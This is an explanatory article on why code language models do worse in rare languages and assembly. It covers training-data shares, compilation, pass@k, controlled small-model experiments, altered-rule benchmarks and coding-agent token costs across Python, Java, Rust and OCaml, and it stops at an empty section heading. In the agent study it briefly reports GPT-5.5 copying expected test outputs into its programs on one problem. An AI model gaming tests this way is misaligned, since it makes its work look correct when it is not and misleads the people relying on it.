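# How language models generalise to unfamiliar code, from rare programming languages to assembly

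## What a code model has seen, and how source code becomes machine instructions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, which for most recent models includes computer code, much of it from GitHub, the site where programmers publish their projects. These models write best in the languages most common in public code, such as Python and JavaScript. They often do worse in rarely used languages, in the instructions of unusual processors, and in code written for one specific chip. Researchers want to know how large this gap is, what causes it and how to close it.

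### Learning code by prediction

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. During pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the text is a loop over a list, `for x in a:`, and the next line begins `s +=`, then `x` is a likely continuation and `return` a very unlikely one. The training program looks up the token that really follows and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

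$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The program then shifts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

A model learns syntax and what programs do when they run only so far as this helps with prediction, because the training procedure specifies neither. Each language therefore shapes the network roughly in proportion to its share of the training tokens, although patterns common to many languages, such as loops and descriptive function names, can carry over from one to another.

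In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or they let it produce answers, score them, and adjust the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Code suits scoring because a computer can do it automatically. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way to speed up assembly, the readable notation for a processor's own instructions. One of their scoring rules gave −1 to a program that failed to compile, the fraction of tests passed to a program that failed some of them, and 1 plus a constant times the speed gain to a program that passed them all. A stricter rule gave the speed gain itself if every test passed and zero if any failed. Because this kind of training doesn't need people to write example answers, post-training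 can, at least in principle, build skill in a language that pre-training barely covered.

### Inside and outside the distribution

The distribution of a training set is what it contains and how often. A task is in-distribution for a model if it resembles material that is common in the training set, and out-of-distribution if similar material is rare or absent there. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on the model as much as on the task. For example, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, trained the largest of their open code models on 619 programming languages but the two smaller ones on only 17 widely used languages, reasoning that a small network has limited capacity to share among languages. Assembly is not among the 17, so the same assembly exercise is rare material for the largest model and close to new for the two smaller ones.

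BigCode, the open collaboration behind StarCoder2, published the model's training data, so anyone can check what it contains. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models. BigCode complained in the documentation for its dataset, *the-stack-v2*, that most earlier projects had described their data collection only in outline and released none of the data. The complaint still applied in 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face repeated it on releasing a successor to the dataset.

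Outsiders have to use proxies to estimate how much of each language is in a company's training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counts the GitHub repositories with each language's topic tag, and finds hundreds to tens of thousands of times as many for Python as for deliberately odd "esoteric" languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) uses a public corpus, on the stated hypothesis that companies' private collections have a similar mix of languages. The hypothesis is reasonable, since everyone can crawl the same GitHub. But both proxies count only published code, and a company can generate more. It could compile its C programs to produce as much assembly as it wanted, and no public count would include it. Post-training data are even harder to estimate.

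### How much of each language

The Stack is the public corpus that researchers most often use to pre-train code models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it the most influential resource for this purpose. The Stack v2 draws on a September 2023 snapshot of the Software Heritage archive, a non-profit collection of the world's public source code.

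Wu and colleagues put the imbalance at around 200 GB each of Python and Java after deduplication, against 12 GB of Rust. These figures match the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model. That data had been filtered for quality as well as stripped of near-identical files. The table gives the sizes Lozhkov and colleagues report before and after that filtering.

| Language | Deduplicated (GB) | In the training set (GB) |
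|---|---|---|
| Java | 548.0 | 199.7 |
| Python | 233.3 | 191.6 |
| C | 202.1 | 114.9 |
| Rust | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| Assembly | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Haskell | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Julia | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Python and Java are nearly tied partly by choice. About 480 GB of Java remained after filtering, and the team cut it to 200 GB to make the amounts of code in the biggest languages more equal. Developers choose the training mix, but the amount of available code limits that choice for low-resource languages (those with little public code).

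The corpus contains 7.7 GB of assembly, one twenty-fifth the amount of Python and about 0.4% of the 1,923 GB total for the 32 languages in the full comparison. That share has grown from 0.2% (1.56 GB) in the training mix of *StarCoder* (2023), the first model in the line. Assembly is scarce by volume, but the corpus contains more of it than of Haskell or Julia.

Each type of processor has its own assembly language, and the 7.7 GB in this comparison combines several of them, so it probably overstates what a model has seen for any one processor. It probably also understates assembly as a whole, because some assembly is labelled separately. *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) lists 646 languages from seven corpora, with separate entries for "Assembly", "Unix Assembly" and the assembly of the Motorola 68K, a processor family from around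 1980.

Compiled programs hardly appear in the training data. BigCode did not store binary files, and the filters for StarCoder2 also removed text files if more than half their content was long runs of hexadecimal digits, the usual way to print raw bytes.

These numbers are a few years old and somewhat too low. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the 2026 successor, covers 224 million repositories up to August 2025, and its training subset is 15.9 TB, roughly eight times as large as its predecessor's. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team building it found that a bug had made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended. The ratios between languages are more reliable than the sizes in gigabytes, but only as orders of magnitude. Hugging Face still warns that widely used languages are heavily overrepresented in the new version.

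### One function in four notations

What a model has to produce differs a good deal between these languages, and a very small function is enough to show how. It adds up an array, a row of numbers that sit one after another in memory. In Python:

```python
def total(a):
    s = 0
    for x in a:
        s += x
    return s
```

A Python list carries its own length, and each number in it carries its own type. A C programmer has to supply both:

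```c
long total(const long *a, long n) {
    long s = 0;
    for (long i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

No processor can execute either text as it stands. Python normally relies on an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions one by one. For C, a compiler translates the source code into a processor's instructions by fixed rules, and it usually works in stages. A front end reads the C and produces an intermediate representation (IR), a form between source code and assembly. In LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, the line `s += a[i]` becomes something like this:

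```
%x = load i64, ptr %p
%t = add i64 %s, %x
```

Here `i64` means a 64-bit whole number and `%p` holds the address of the current element. The IR can contain any number of such named values and doesn't specify most details of the processor. Further stages rewrite the IR to make the program faster or smaller. Then a back end for the target type of processor chooses that processor's instructions and prints them as assembly. An assembler turns the assembly into machine code, the bytes that the processor executes.

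Many languages compile to the same IR, so it can also be used in training to link them. Lozhkov and colleagues compiled about four million short programs in eleven languages, from C++ to Haskell and Nim, and trained StarCoder2 on the source code paired with its LLVM IR. They hoped the shared form would tie constructs in rare languages to similar ones in common languages. Repository counts don't include manufactured data of this kind.

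The set of instructions that a type of processor can execute is its instruction set architecture (ISA). Many PCs and servers have processors of the x86-64 type, while nearly all phones use ARM. A plain hand translation of the C function into x86-64 assembly looks like this:

```
total:
    xor  eax, eax              # s = 0
    xor  ecx, ecx              # i = 0
next:
    cmp  rcx, rsi              # compare i with n
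    jge  done                  # leave the loop if i >= n
    add  rax, [rdi + rcx*8]    # s += a[i]
    inc  rcx                   # i++
    jmp  next
done:
    ret
```

And into 64-bit ARM:

```
total:
    mov  x2, #0                // s = 0
    mov  x3, #0                // i = 0
next:
    cmp  x3, x1
    b.ge done
    ldr  x4, [x0, x3, lsl #3]  // fetch a[i]
    add  x2, x2, x4            // s += a[i]
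    add  x3, x3, #1            // i++
    b    next
done:
    mov  x0, x2
    ret
```

Registers, a small fixed set of storage slots inside the processor, replace the variable names. The x86-64 version uses `rax`, `rcx`, `rsi` and `rdi`, and the ARM version uses `x0` to `x4`. (`eax` is the lower half of `rax`, and clearing it clears all of `rax`.) Whoever writes the code must keep track of which register holds which value. An x86-64 `add` can read a number directly from memory, while ARM needs a separate `ldr` instruction to fetch the number first.

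Memory addresses are now explicit as well. Each element is 8 bytes, so element `i` is at the array's starting address plus 8 times `i`. In the x86-64 code, this address is `rdi + rcx*8`. The ARM code shifts `x3` left by three bits, which multiplies it by 8. A mistake here, such as writing 4 instead of 8, produces a program that assembles and runs without an error message but returns a wrong sum.

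The x86-64 code also depends on a calling convention that the text does not show. A calling convention is an agreement about which registers carry a function's arguments and result and which ones the function must leave intact. Under the convention that Linux and macOS share, the array's address arrives in `rdi` and its length in `rsi`, and the caller reads the result from `rax`. On Windows the address arrives in `rcx`, and the third line of the listing would overwrite it before the loop began.

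Machine code lacks the remaining aids to reading. The instruction `add rax, [rdi + rcx*8]` becomes the four bytes `48 03 04 CF`. The last byte is 11 001 111 in binary, where 11 stands for the factor 8, 001 for `rcx` and 111 for `rdi`. Jumps no longer use labels such as `next`. Each contains the distance in bytes to its target, so adding an instruction inside the loop changes the distance in every jump that crosses it.

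The table below compares the four versions. The token column counts each name, number, operator and punctuation mark as one token and leaves out comments. A model's tokenizer splits the text differently and tends to break unusual strings into more tokens.

| Version | Lines | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5 | 19 |
| C | 6 | 42 |
| x86-64 assembly | 11 | 35 |
| ARM assembly | 13 | 50 |

At this size, assembly has more lines than C but is hardly longer overall. Real compiler output can be much longer. Wei and colleagues compiled several thousand programming-contest programs with the GCC compiler at its highest optimisation level, and an average of 22 lines of C became 130 lines of assembly. They had picked programs that gain the most from optimisation, so the usual ratio may well be lower.

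### Measuring success, and three explanations for failure

Most tests of code models give the model a problem, run its program on a set of inputs and count the problem as solved only if every output is right. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts does. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

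$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. If two of eight attempts pass, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is about 79% and pass@8 is 100%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

A high pass@k with a low pass@1 means that the model can find a solution but does not find it reliably. Each of the k attempts is made without access to the results of the others. A coding agent, by contrast, is a model that can edit files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. It receives execution feedback, which is the error messages, outputs or test results from compiling or running its code. Success within eight independent attempts therefore measures a different ability from success after eight rounds of correction, even when both use the same amount of compute.

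Suppose a model solves nearly all of a set of problems in Python but less than half of them in a rare language. The difference has at least three possible explanations.

The scarcity explanation is that the model saw too little of the language in training to properly learn its syntax, libraries or idioms. If that is right, more training text in the language, or post-training on it, should close the gap without any change to the language itself.

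The structural explanation is that the language is harder to write, however much of it a model has seen. Its programs may be longer, or their correctness may depend on hidden state, as the array function depends on the value in `rdi`. Some of the gap would then remain even with equal amounts of training.

According to the feedback explanation, most of the gap comes from the conditions of the test. A human newcomer to a language makes up for patchy knowledge by reading the compiler's error messages and trying again, but a model that must write a whole program in one attempt, without running it, cannot. If this explanation is right, a model given the same tools should score nearly as well in the unfamiliar language as it does in Python.

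More than one of these can be true of the same language. Sharma and Chopra, for instance, give both scarce data and deliberately awkward syntax as reasons why esoteric languages are hard for models. Assembly is rarer than Python and also has more hidden state, so we cannot tell from a low score alone which of the two caused it.

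## Small models whose training data are fully known

Because commercial training data are secret, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, invented a language small enough that they could generate every program up to a fixed size. They chose which of these programs each model would see in training, so they could measure how far any test program lay from the nearest training program.

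### A language of seven million programs

A program in this language is a formula in one variable, x, built from the four arithmetic operations and five functions (sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root), with at most six operators. The language has no written numbers, but a program can build some, such as 0 (`x - x`) and 1 (`exp(x - x)`). Voigt and his co-authors removed formulas that rarely give a valid result, which left about 7 million distinct programs.

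The model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden program and has to write a program that produces the same outputs. If the pairs include (1, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 12), `x*x + x` may be the answer, and `x*(x + x/x)` would be equally correct.

The models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and have two to eight layers. Judging by its dimensions, the largest has roughly 14 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), whereas large language models have billions. A small input network converts each pair of numbers into the transformer's internal form, so the transformer doesn't have to process digits. The transformer then writes the program one symbol at a time. Each model was trained on a million programs, which took 2 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Each test set had 1,000 programs. The scores below are averages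 over five runs.

Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between programs in two ways. For structure, they cut each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, counted the pieces and compressed the counts into 32 numbers. For behaviour, they ran the program on a fixed series of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed the result into another 32 numbers. Each program is then a point in two spaces, and the distance between two programs in each space is the straight-line distance between their points.

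The two measures often give different results. For example, `x*x + x` and `x*(x + x/x)` behave identically but have different structures, while `x*sin(x)` and `x/sin(x)` differ by a single symbol but have very different graphs.

### Familiar kinds of program in new proportions

Density generalisation means handling a change in how often each kind of program appears. For example, nine in ten training programs might be plain arithmetic and one in ten might contain a sine, with these proportions reversed in the test set. The model has then trained on both kinds, but mostly on arithmetic. The individual test programs are all new, because the researchers kept a fifth of all programs out of training.

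They drew three training samples from the same 7 million programs. One was spread evenly over structures and another evenly over behaviours. The third, which they call diverse, weighted each distinct function equally, however many ways there are to write it. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded (pass@1) for every combination of training and test sample.

| Training sample | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
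|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Even over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained evenly over behaviours has the best score in the table, but loses two thirds of it on the other two tests. Nothing was missing from its training range, so the different proportions were enough to cause the drop. The model trained on the diverse sample scored about 19% on every test, and even slightly beat the model trained on the structure sample on the structure test. Assembly is in a roughly comparable position in the training data of the largest StarCoder2 model, where it is present but rare.

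### Programs outside everything seen

The support of a training set is the region its programs cover, and support generalisation means succeeding on programs outside that region. A program can be outside the support in structure or in behaviour. For example, `sin(exp(x))` would be outside in structure if no training program placed one function directly inside another, and a program that produces a wave would be outside in behaviour if every training program produced a steadily rising curve.

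To test this, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each space and drew a boundary around the 80% of programs nearest to it. They trained only on programs inside the boundary and tested on unseen programs from inside and outside it.

New behaviours did not lower the success rate, which was 13.1% on both inner and outer programs. New structures lowered it from 18.8% to 13.0%. The drop of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is relative; the absolute drop is about six percentage points. The models already failed four times out of five on programs similar to those they had trained on, so unfamiliar structure explains only a small part of their failures. The outer programs also use the same ten symbols as the inner ones, so the experiment does not test how models handle the new keywords and libraries of a real low-resource language.

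The six points may understate the difficulty. Any program with the right outputs passes, so a model can solve a problem from outside the boundary by writing a program with a familiar structure that computes the same function. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers kept only the shortest program for each function, so that the training set no longer contained other versions of the test programs. The relative fall on new structures grew to 56%, but this was a fall in the success rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. The researchers attribute these very low scores to the missing alternatives, but the training set had also shrunk from a million programs to 100,000, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

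Syntax caused few of the failures in the main experiment, where models produced invalid programs on only about 20 to 26 of the 1,000 problems in each test. Many of the wrong answers gave a curve close to the correct one. When the training and test samples differed, the problems the models solved tended to be closer to a training program than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models interpolate between remembered examples rather than compose programs from first principles. This conclusion fits the results on structure better than the results on behaviour, where testing outside the training region made no difference.

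### More compute, more attempts

Larger models did better on every test, but the gains were log-linear, so each equal improvement required multiplying the compute by the same factor. The absolute gap on new structures widened as the models grew. The researchers interpret this as a fundamental bottleneck in the architecture, but they tested only models of two to eight layers, which is limited evidence for that conclusion.

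With ten samples per problem (pass@10), success rose to 41.6% inside the structural boundary and 30.5% outside it. The gap in percentage points nearly doubled, and the relative fall was still 27%. A user could benefit from all ten attempts in this task because the 1,000 pairs that describe the problem also serve as its test. A short script could run the ten programs and keep one that fits the pairs. This crude form of execution feedback would raise success on unfamiliar structures well above what a single attempt achieves on familiar ones.

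The researchers only propose search, in the form of an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines programs to supply structures that a transformer rarely produces by itself. They also didn't let the models reason in writing before answering, which most large models now do.

Voigt and colleagues extend their result to commercial models, arguing that these often score above 90% on coding benchmarks because their internet-scale training data include something close to almost any benchmark problem. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it. It shows that distance from the training set matters for small models when the researchers control everything else. Large models are also trained on textbooks and language manuals, and may have learned ways of working through a problem that a 14-million-parameter network trained on formulas could not.

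### A familiar language with altered rules

Outsiders can't measure these distances for a commercial model because its training data are secret. But they can change one rule of a language the model certainly knows, so that following the old rule gives a wrong answer. The old rule is bound to be far more common in the training data than the new one.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) reported the first such experiments. The researchers took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and placed a line such as `len, print = print, len` before each. This valid Python line swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that `print(x)` returns the length of x. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the original function body, now wrong, and to a corrected one. Every model preferred the wrong body every time, and in some families the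 larger models preferred it more strongly. Chat models were asked to choose between the two versions, and the best of them picked the right one 18% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, told models to assume a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. The accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, fell from 73.5% to 24.8% at predicting what a program returns. Its accuracy at writing programs fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on the 53 problems where the change matters. GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction, since it got 91% of very simple lookups right under the new rule, but it failed to keep applying the rule through a longer task.

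*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven newer models on a cut-down version of C. The prompt contains the complete rules of the language in a formal notation, and the model must work out the final value of every variable without running the program. In one variant, operators swap meanings, so `+` subtracts, `<` means "greater than", and `x = (5 + 2)` sets x to 3. In the other, letters from the extinct Caucasian Albanian alphabet replace the operators and keywords. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models on programs written by people, with a median length of 19 lines.

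| Model | Normal rules | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B (open) | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| DS-Llama 70B (open) | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning in writing (OpenAI) | 78% | 2% | 38% |

Most of these models have more trouble with a familiar symbol that has a new meaning than with one that rarely appears in their training data. Scarcity alone doesn't predict this, because both altered languages are equally scarce in the training data. The old meaning seems to interfere. If so, a rare language that resembles a common one but behaves differently could cause more errors than one that resembles no other language.

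The scores also depend heavily on how the rules are written. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same rules in a second notation, which breaks each computation into smaller steps, QwQ's score on swapped operators fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. Most models could match individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in either notation, so they weren't simply unable to read the rules.

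Models also do worse on longer programs, even when operators keep their usual meanings. On machine-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the normal rules and 26% with swapped operators.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier task in the same language. Models must predict whether a program runs or breaks a rule, and if it breaks one, which. The study tested only open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. On the human-written programs, the median drop was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for unknown symbols, whereas in the earlier results swapped operators caused the larger drop.

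The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. The programs contain five kinds of error, including division by zero and a `break` outside a loop. The swap does not change `break`, `continue` or the remainder operator, so division by zero is the only error that looks different afterwards. Division by zero accounts for a sixth of the programs, and the strongest models lost about 20 points. Reasoning in writing also helped far more with unknown symbols than with swapped operators. It raised the score of Ministral 3 14B, an open model from the French company Mistral, from 32% to 91% on the first and from 75% to 79% on the second.

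A drop of this kind is good evidence that part of a model's normal score depends on the usual meanings of symbols, even when nobody outside the company has seen the training data. It can't show how far a real task lies from those data, or how many examples would remove the drop. It also says little about coding agents, which can run a program when the language has an interpreter and don't have to trace 800 lines in their heads. And the title of the 2025 paper is too sweeping for the best model in it. In 2023 every model failed the name swap, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed swapped operators almost perfectly on short programs. The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, so the results are no guide to the limits of current ones. (Models that learn a whole new language from a specification in the prompt are a separate case, which comes up later with invented instruction sets.)

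Both of these benchmarks have models read programs. When models write programs under altered rules, their errors are less visible. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano wrote 1,500 scripts for altered versions of a well-known data format from RSA cryptography. It ignored the alteration completely in only 1.1% of the scripts, but in another 18.0% it followed the new rules only partly, for no apparent reason. Just 17.5% were fully correct, though some of the altered rules contradicted each other, so no script could have satisfied them. About 96% of all the scripts ran on the first attempt, so an agent that checked only for error messages would have accepted most of the faulty ones.

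## The same contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml

Another way to measure the effect of unfamiliarity is to give a model the same problem in several real languages, which keeps the problem's difficulty constant.

### Python exercises in nineteen languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of this kind. It used 18 compilers to convert two collections of short Python exercises into other languages. Each compiler is about 200 lines long because it translates only the function's signature, the tests and the comment that describes the task, and leaves the body for the model to write.

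They sorted the languages into four classes by popularity. Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, did best in the most popular class, but below that its performance did not closely follow popularity. On HumanEval, the harder of the two collections, it solved 45.9% of the problems in Python and slightly more in JavaScript. It also solved more than 40% in Lua, a small scripting language that accounts for 0.2% of activity on GitHub. The estimated drop in performance from the most popular class was about the same for the "low" class, which includes Rust and Swift, as for the "niche" class below it.

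Some of Codex's errors were carried over from more common languages. In Racket, a niche language, it used the keyword `return`, which Racket doesn't have. It also started writing Markdown, the notation for formatted web text, probably because Racket files open with `#lang racket` and Markdown headings also start with `#`. The altered versions of C caused similar interference. Checking types before a program runs made no overall difference to Codex's scores, which is some evidence against the idea that stricter languages are always harder.

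### Twelve languages, one attempt

Contest problems are harder than these exercises. LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, collects them from three competition websites and records their release dates, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The original benchmark accepts only Python. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) converted every problem so that a program in any language can solve it by reading text input and printing the answer, then tested 24 open models in twelve languages. The models had to write a complete program in one attempt, without running it.

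Scores vary a good deal between the twelve languages, even though all of them are widely used. On problems from February to May 2025, the average score over all models was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, between 33% and 39% in most of the others, and below 29% in Scala. Models also differ widely from one another, and the table shows pass@1 for five of them.

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Ruby | Scala |
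|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 62.4% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | 27.5% | 26.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% | 24.5% |

Every company has access to the same public Rust code, yet Qwen3's score drops 26 points in Rust and GPT-OSS's drops less than one, so scarcity of public code can't be the whole explanation. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the collapse in the Nvidia model's scores outside Python to a lack of explicit training in several languages. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model of the same size, is much weaker in Python but scores nearly the same in every language in the table. This suggests that post-training on reasoning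 in one language can raise the score in that language much more than in most others.

Part of the spread may come from the test itself. In their appendix, Ivanova and colleagues list Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and the Mono compiler for C#, although their main text mentions the much newer .NET 8. Correct modern Scala code could fail to compile under such an old version. GPT-OSS did worst in Scala and C#.

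With ten attempts per problem (pass@10), the gaps between languages nearly disappear for the strongest models. GPT-OSS solved 87% of problems in Python and 84% in Scala, and Qwen3 solved 87% in Python and 82% in Rust. These models mostly lack reliability in their weaker languages. But Nvidia's model still solved only 18% in Rust, against 84% in Python.

### Two thousand runs with the tests in view

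Programmers now usually give a coding agent the tests and let it work until the tests pass. Wu and colleagues studied this in July 2026. They drew 100 problems at random from the 499 in LiveCodeBench that don't depend on Python, and called the set MiniLCB. Five models attempted each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. OCaml is a functional language with strict type checking, and The Stack v2 contains even less of it than of Rust.

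Each agent worked in a small project folder that contained all the tests for the problem (a median of 22) and a script to run them. Wu and his co-authors configured the build tools for Rust and OCaml in advance, and their prompt instructed the agent to submit as soon as the tests passed. A run ended after 40 turns or ten minutes if the agent hadn't submitted by then. The agents could see the expected outputs and could have copied them into their programs, but the researchers found only two cases of this, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem.

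Accuracy varied little by language for four of the five models. GPT-5.5 solved 100 problems in Python, 99 in Java, 98 in Rust and 97 in OCaml, where solving a problem means finding a program that passes every test. Qwen had the widest range of the four, from 84 in Python to 77 in OCaml. The fifth model, Gemma, a small open model from Google, solved only 62 problems in OCaml, compared with 82 to 86 in each of the other languages.

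Two of the models solved at least 97 problems in every language, so their scores could hardly differ between languages. Many of the problems are also older than the models, so the training data may have included solutions to them. Ivanova and colleagues found that scores are lower on problems published after a model's training cutoff. The small differences in accuracy therefore don't mean that the four languages are equally easy for these models.

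### Estimating the price of a language

The cost of a run is more sensitive than a pass mark. Wu and colleagues measured it in output tokens, which include the model's reasoning as well as its code and commands. Some problems need many times more tokens than others in any language, so they separated the two influences with a mixed-effects model, fitted to each of the five language models in turn:

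$$\log(\text{tokens}_{p,\ell}) = \alpha + \beta_\ell + u_p + \varepsilon_{p,\ell}$$

Here $p$ is the problem and $\ell$ is the language. The term $u_p$ is higher for problems that take more tokens in every language. The term $\beta_\ell$ is the effect of the language, which is set to zero for Python, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. Because the equation uses logarithms, adding $\beta_\ell$ multiplies the number of tokens by $e^{\beta_\ell}$.

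For Qwen in OCaml, $\beta$ is about 0.525, so a problem typically takes $e^{0.525} \approx 1.69$ times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. A problem that takes 3,000 tokens in Python would typically take about 5,070 in OCaml. The 95% confidence interval for the typical ratio is 1.44 to 1.98, but the ratios for single problems can lie far outside it.

Cruder comparisons give very different results. Qwen's median run is three times as long in OCaml as in Python (8,546 tokens against 2,830), but its mean run is only 12% longer, because the mean depends heavily on a few hard problems that take huge numbers of tokens in either language. The mixed-effects model compares the languages on the same problems, and the logarithm keeps the longest runs from dominating. Controlling for the problem is important because the problem accounts for 73% to 97% of the variance, depending on the language model.

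The table gives the ratios to Python with their confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) |
| Qwen3.6 35B (Alibaba) | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) |
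| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) |

Every model has a significant penalty in OCaml, and every model except Gemma has one in Java and Rust. Gemma's OCaml penalty is probably underestimated, because 51 of its 100 OCaml runs ended at the time or turn limit, compared with 18 in Python, and whatever those runs would have used after the limit wasn't counted.

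The Java results don't fit the scarcity explanation well. Public code contains about as much Java as Python, yet four models use between 18% and 34% more tokens for Java, and GPT-5.5 uses as many for Java as for OCaml. Either something about Java itself takes more tokens, or the companies use more Python in post-training.

The ratios also describe token use on a typical problem better than they describe total token use. Including tokens from failed runs, Sonnet used 6,099 tokens per solved problem in Python, 5,648 in OCaml and 4,534 in Rust. Python's figure was the highest of the four languages. With one run of each of 100 problems, a few very long runs can reverse the order.

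### Where the extra tokens went

To find out what the agents did, Wu and colleagues tested every version of the solution that an agent had saved. They used a small OpenAI model to label the work between consecutive versions, then reviewed the labels by hand.

The two small models spent a much larger share of their steps on repairs in OCaml than in the other three languages. Averaged over problems, the share was 42% for Gemma and 38% for Qwen, compared with 6% to 13% in the other languages. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile. On one problem, Gemma kept the same algorithm throughout but got stuck on type errors 14 times, and for several turns it alternated between two earlier attempts without changing either. Then it identified the error, and the program passed every test. A targeted fix of this kind accounted for 60% of Gemma's escapes from such loops, so it lacked knowledge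 of OCaml rather than a way to solve the problem.

The extra tokens did not come from longer programs, at least for the three open models. Their median run took about 4,200 more tokens in OCaml than in Python, but their median solution was only 82 tokens longer. At 272 tokens, the median OCaml solution was about as long as the median in Java or Rust.

Repairs can't explain Sonnet's penalty in OCaml, because they took up only about 6% of its tokens there, a smaller share than in Python. GPT-5.5 uses so few tokens that the length of the program begins to matter. Its median run used 643 tokens in Python and 834 in Rust. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the length of its programs, but if they are about as long as those of the open models, longer code would account for more than half of the difference between Python and Rust, and about a quarter of the difference between Python and OCaml.

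Agents also reworked solutions that already passed. Gemma did this most, typically producing more than 3,000 tokens after its first correct program, whatever the language. GPT-5.5 usually stopped after about 40, roughly the number needed to submit. Gemma often hadn't run the tests, so it had no confirmation that its program was correct. On one Python problem, it had a correct solution on its second turn, spent the rest of the run polishing it, and ran out of time without submitting. Unfamiliarity with the language doesn't explain the habit, since polishing and speed improvements took up 28% of Gemma's tokens in Python and only 5% in OCaml. These extra tokens raise the Python baseline, which may be one reason why Gemma shows no penalty for Java.

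The models spent some of the remaining tokens on Python code. GPT-5.5 ran Python while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes for a full prototype. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests the first time. Models also tend to pick Python when they can choose, and when working in esoteric languages, some agents write Python programs that generate the target code. Prototyping lets a model find the algorithm separately from writing it in the less familiar language, which uses more tokens but can preserve accuracy.

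### When a gap in accuracy becomes a gap in cost

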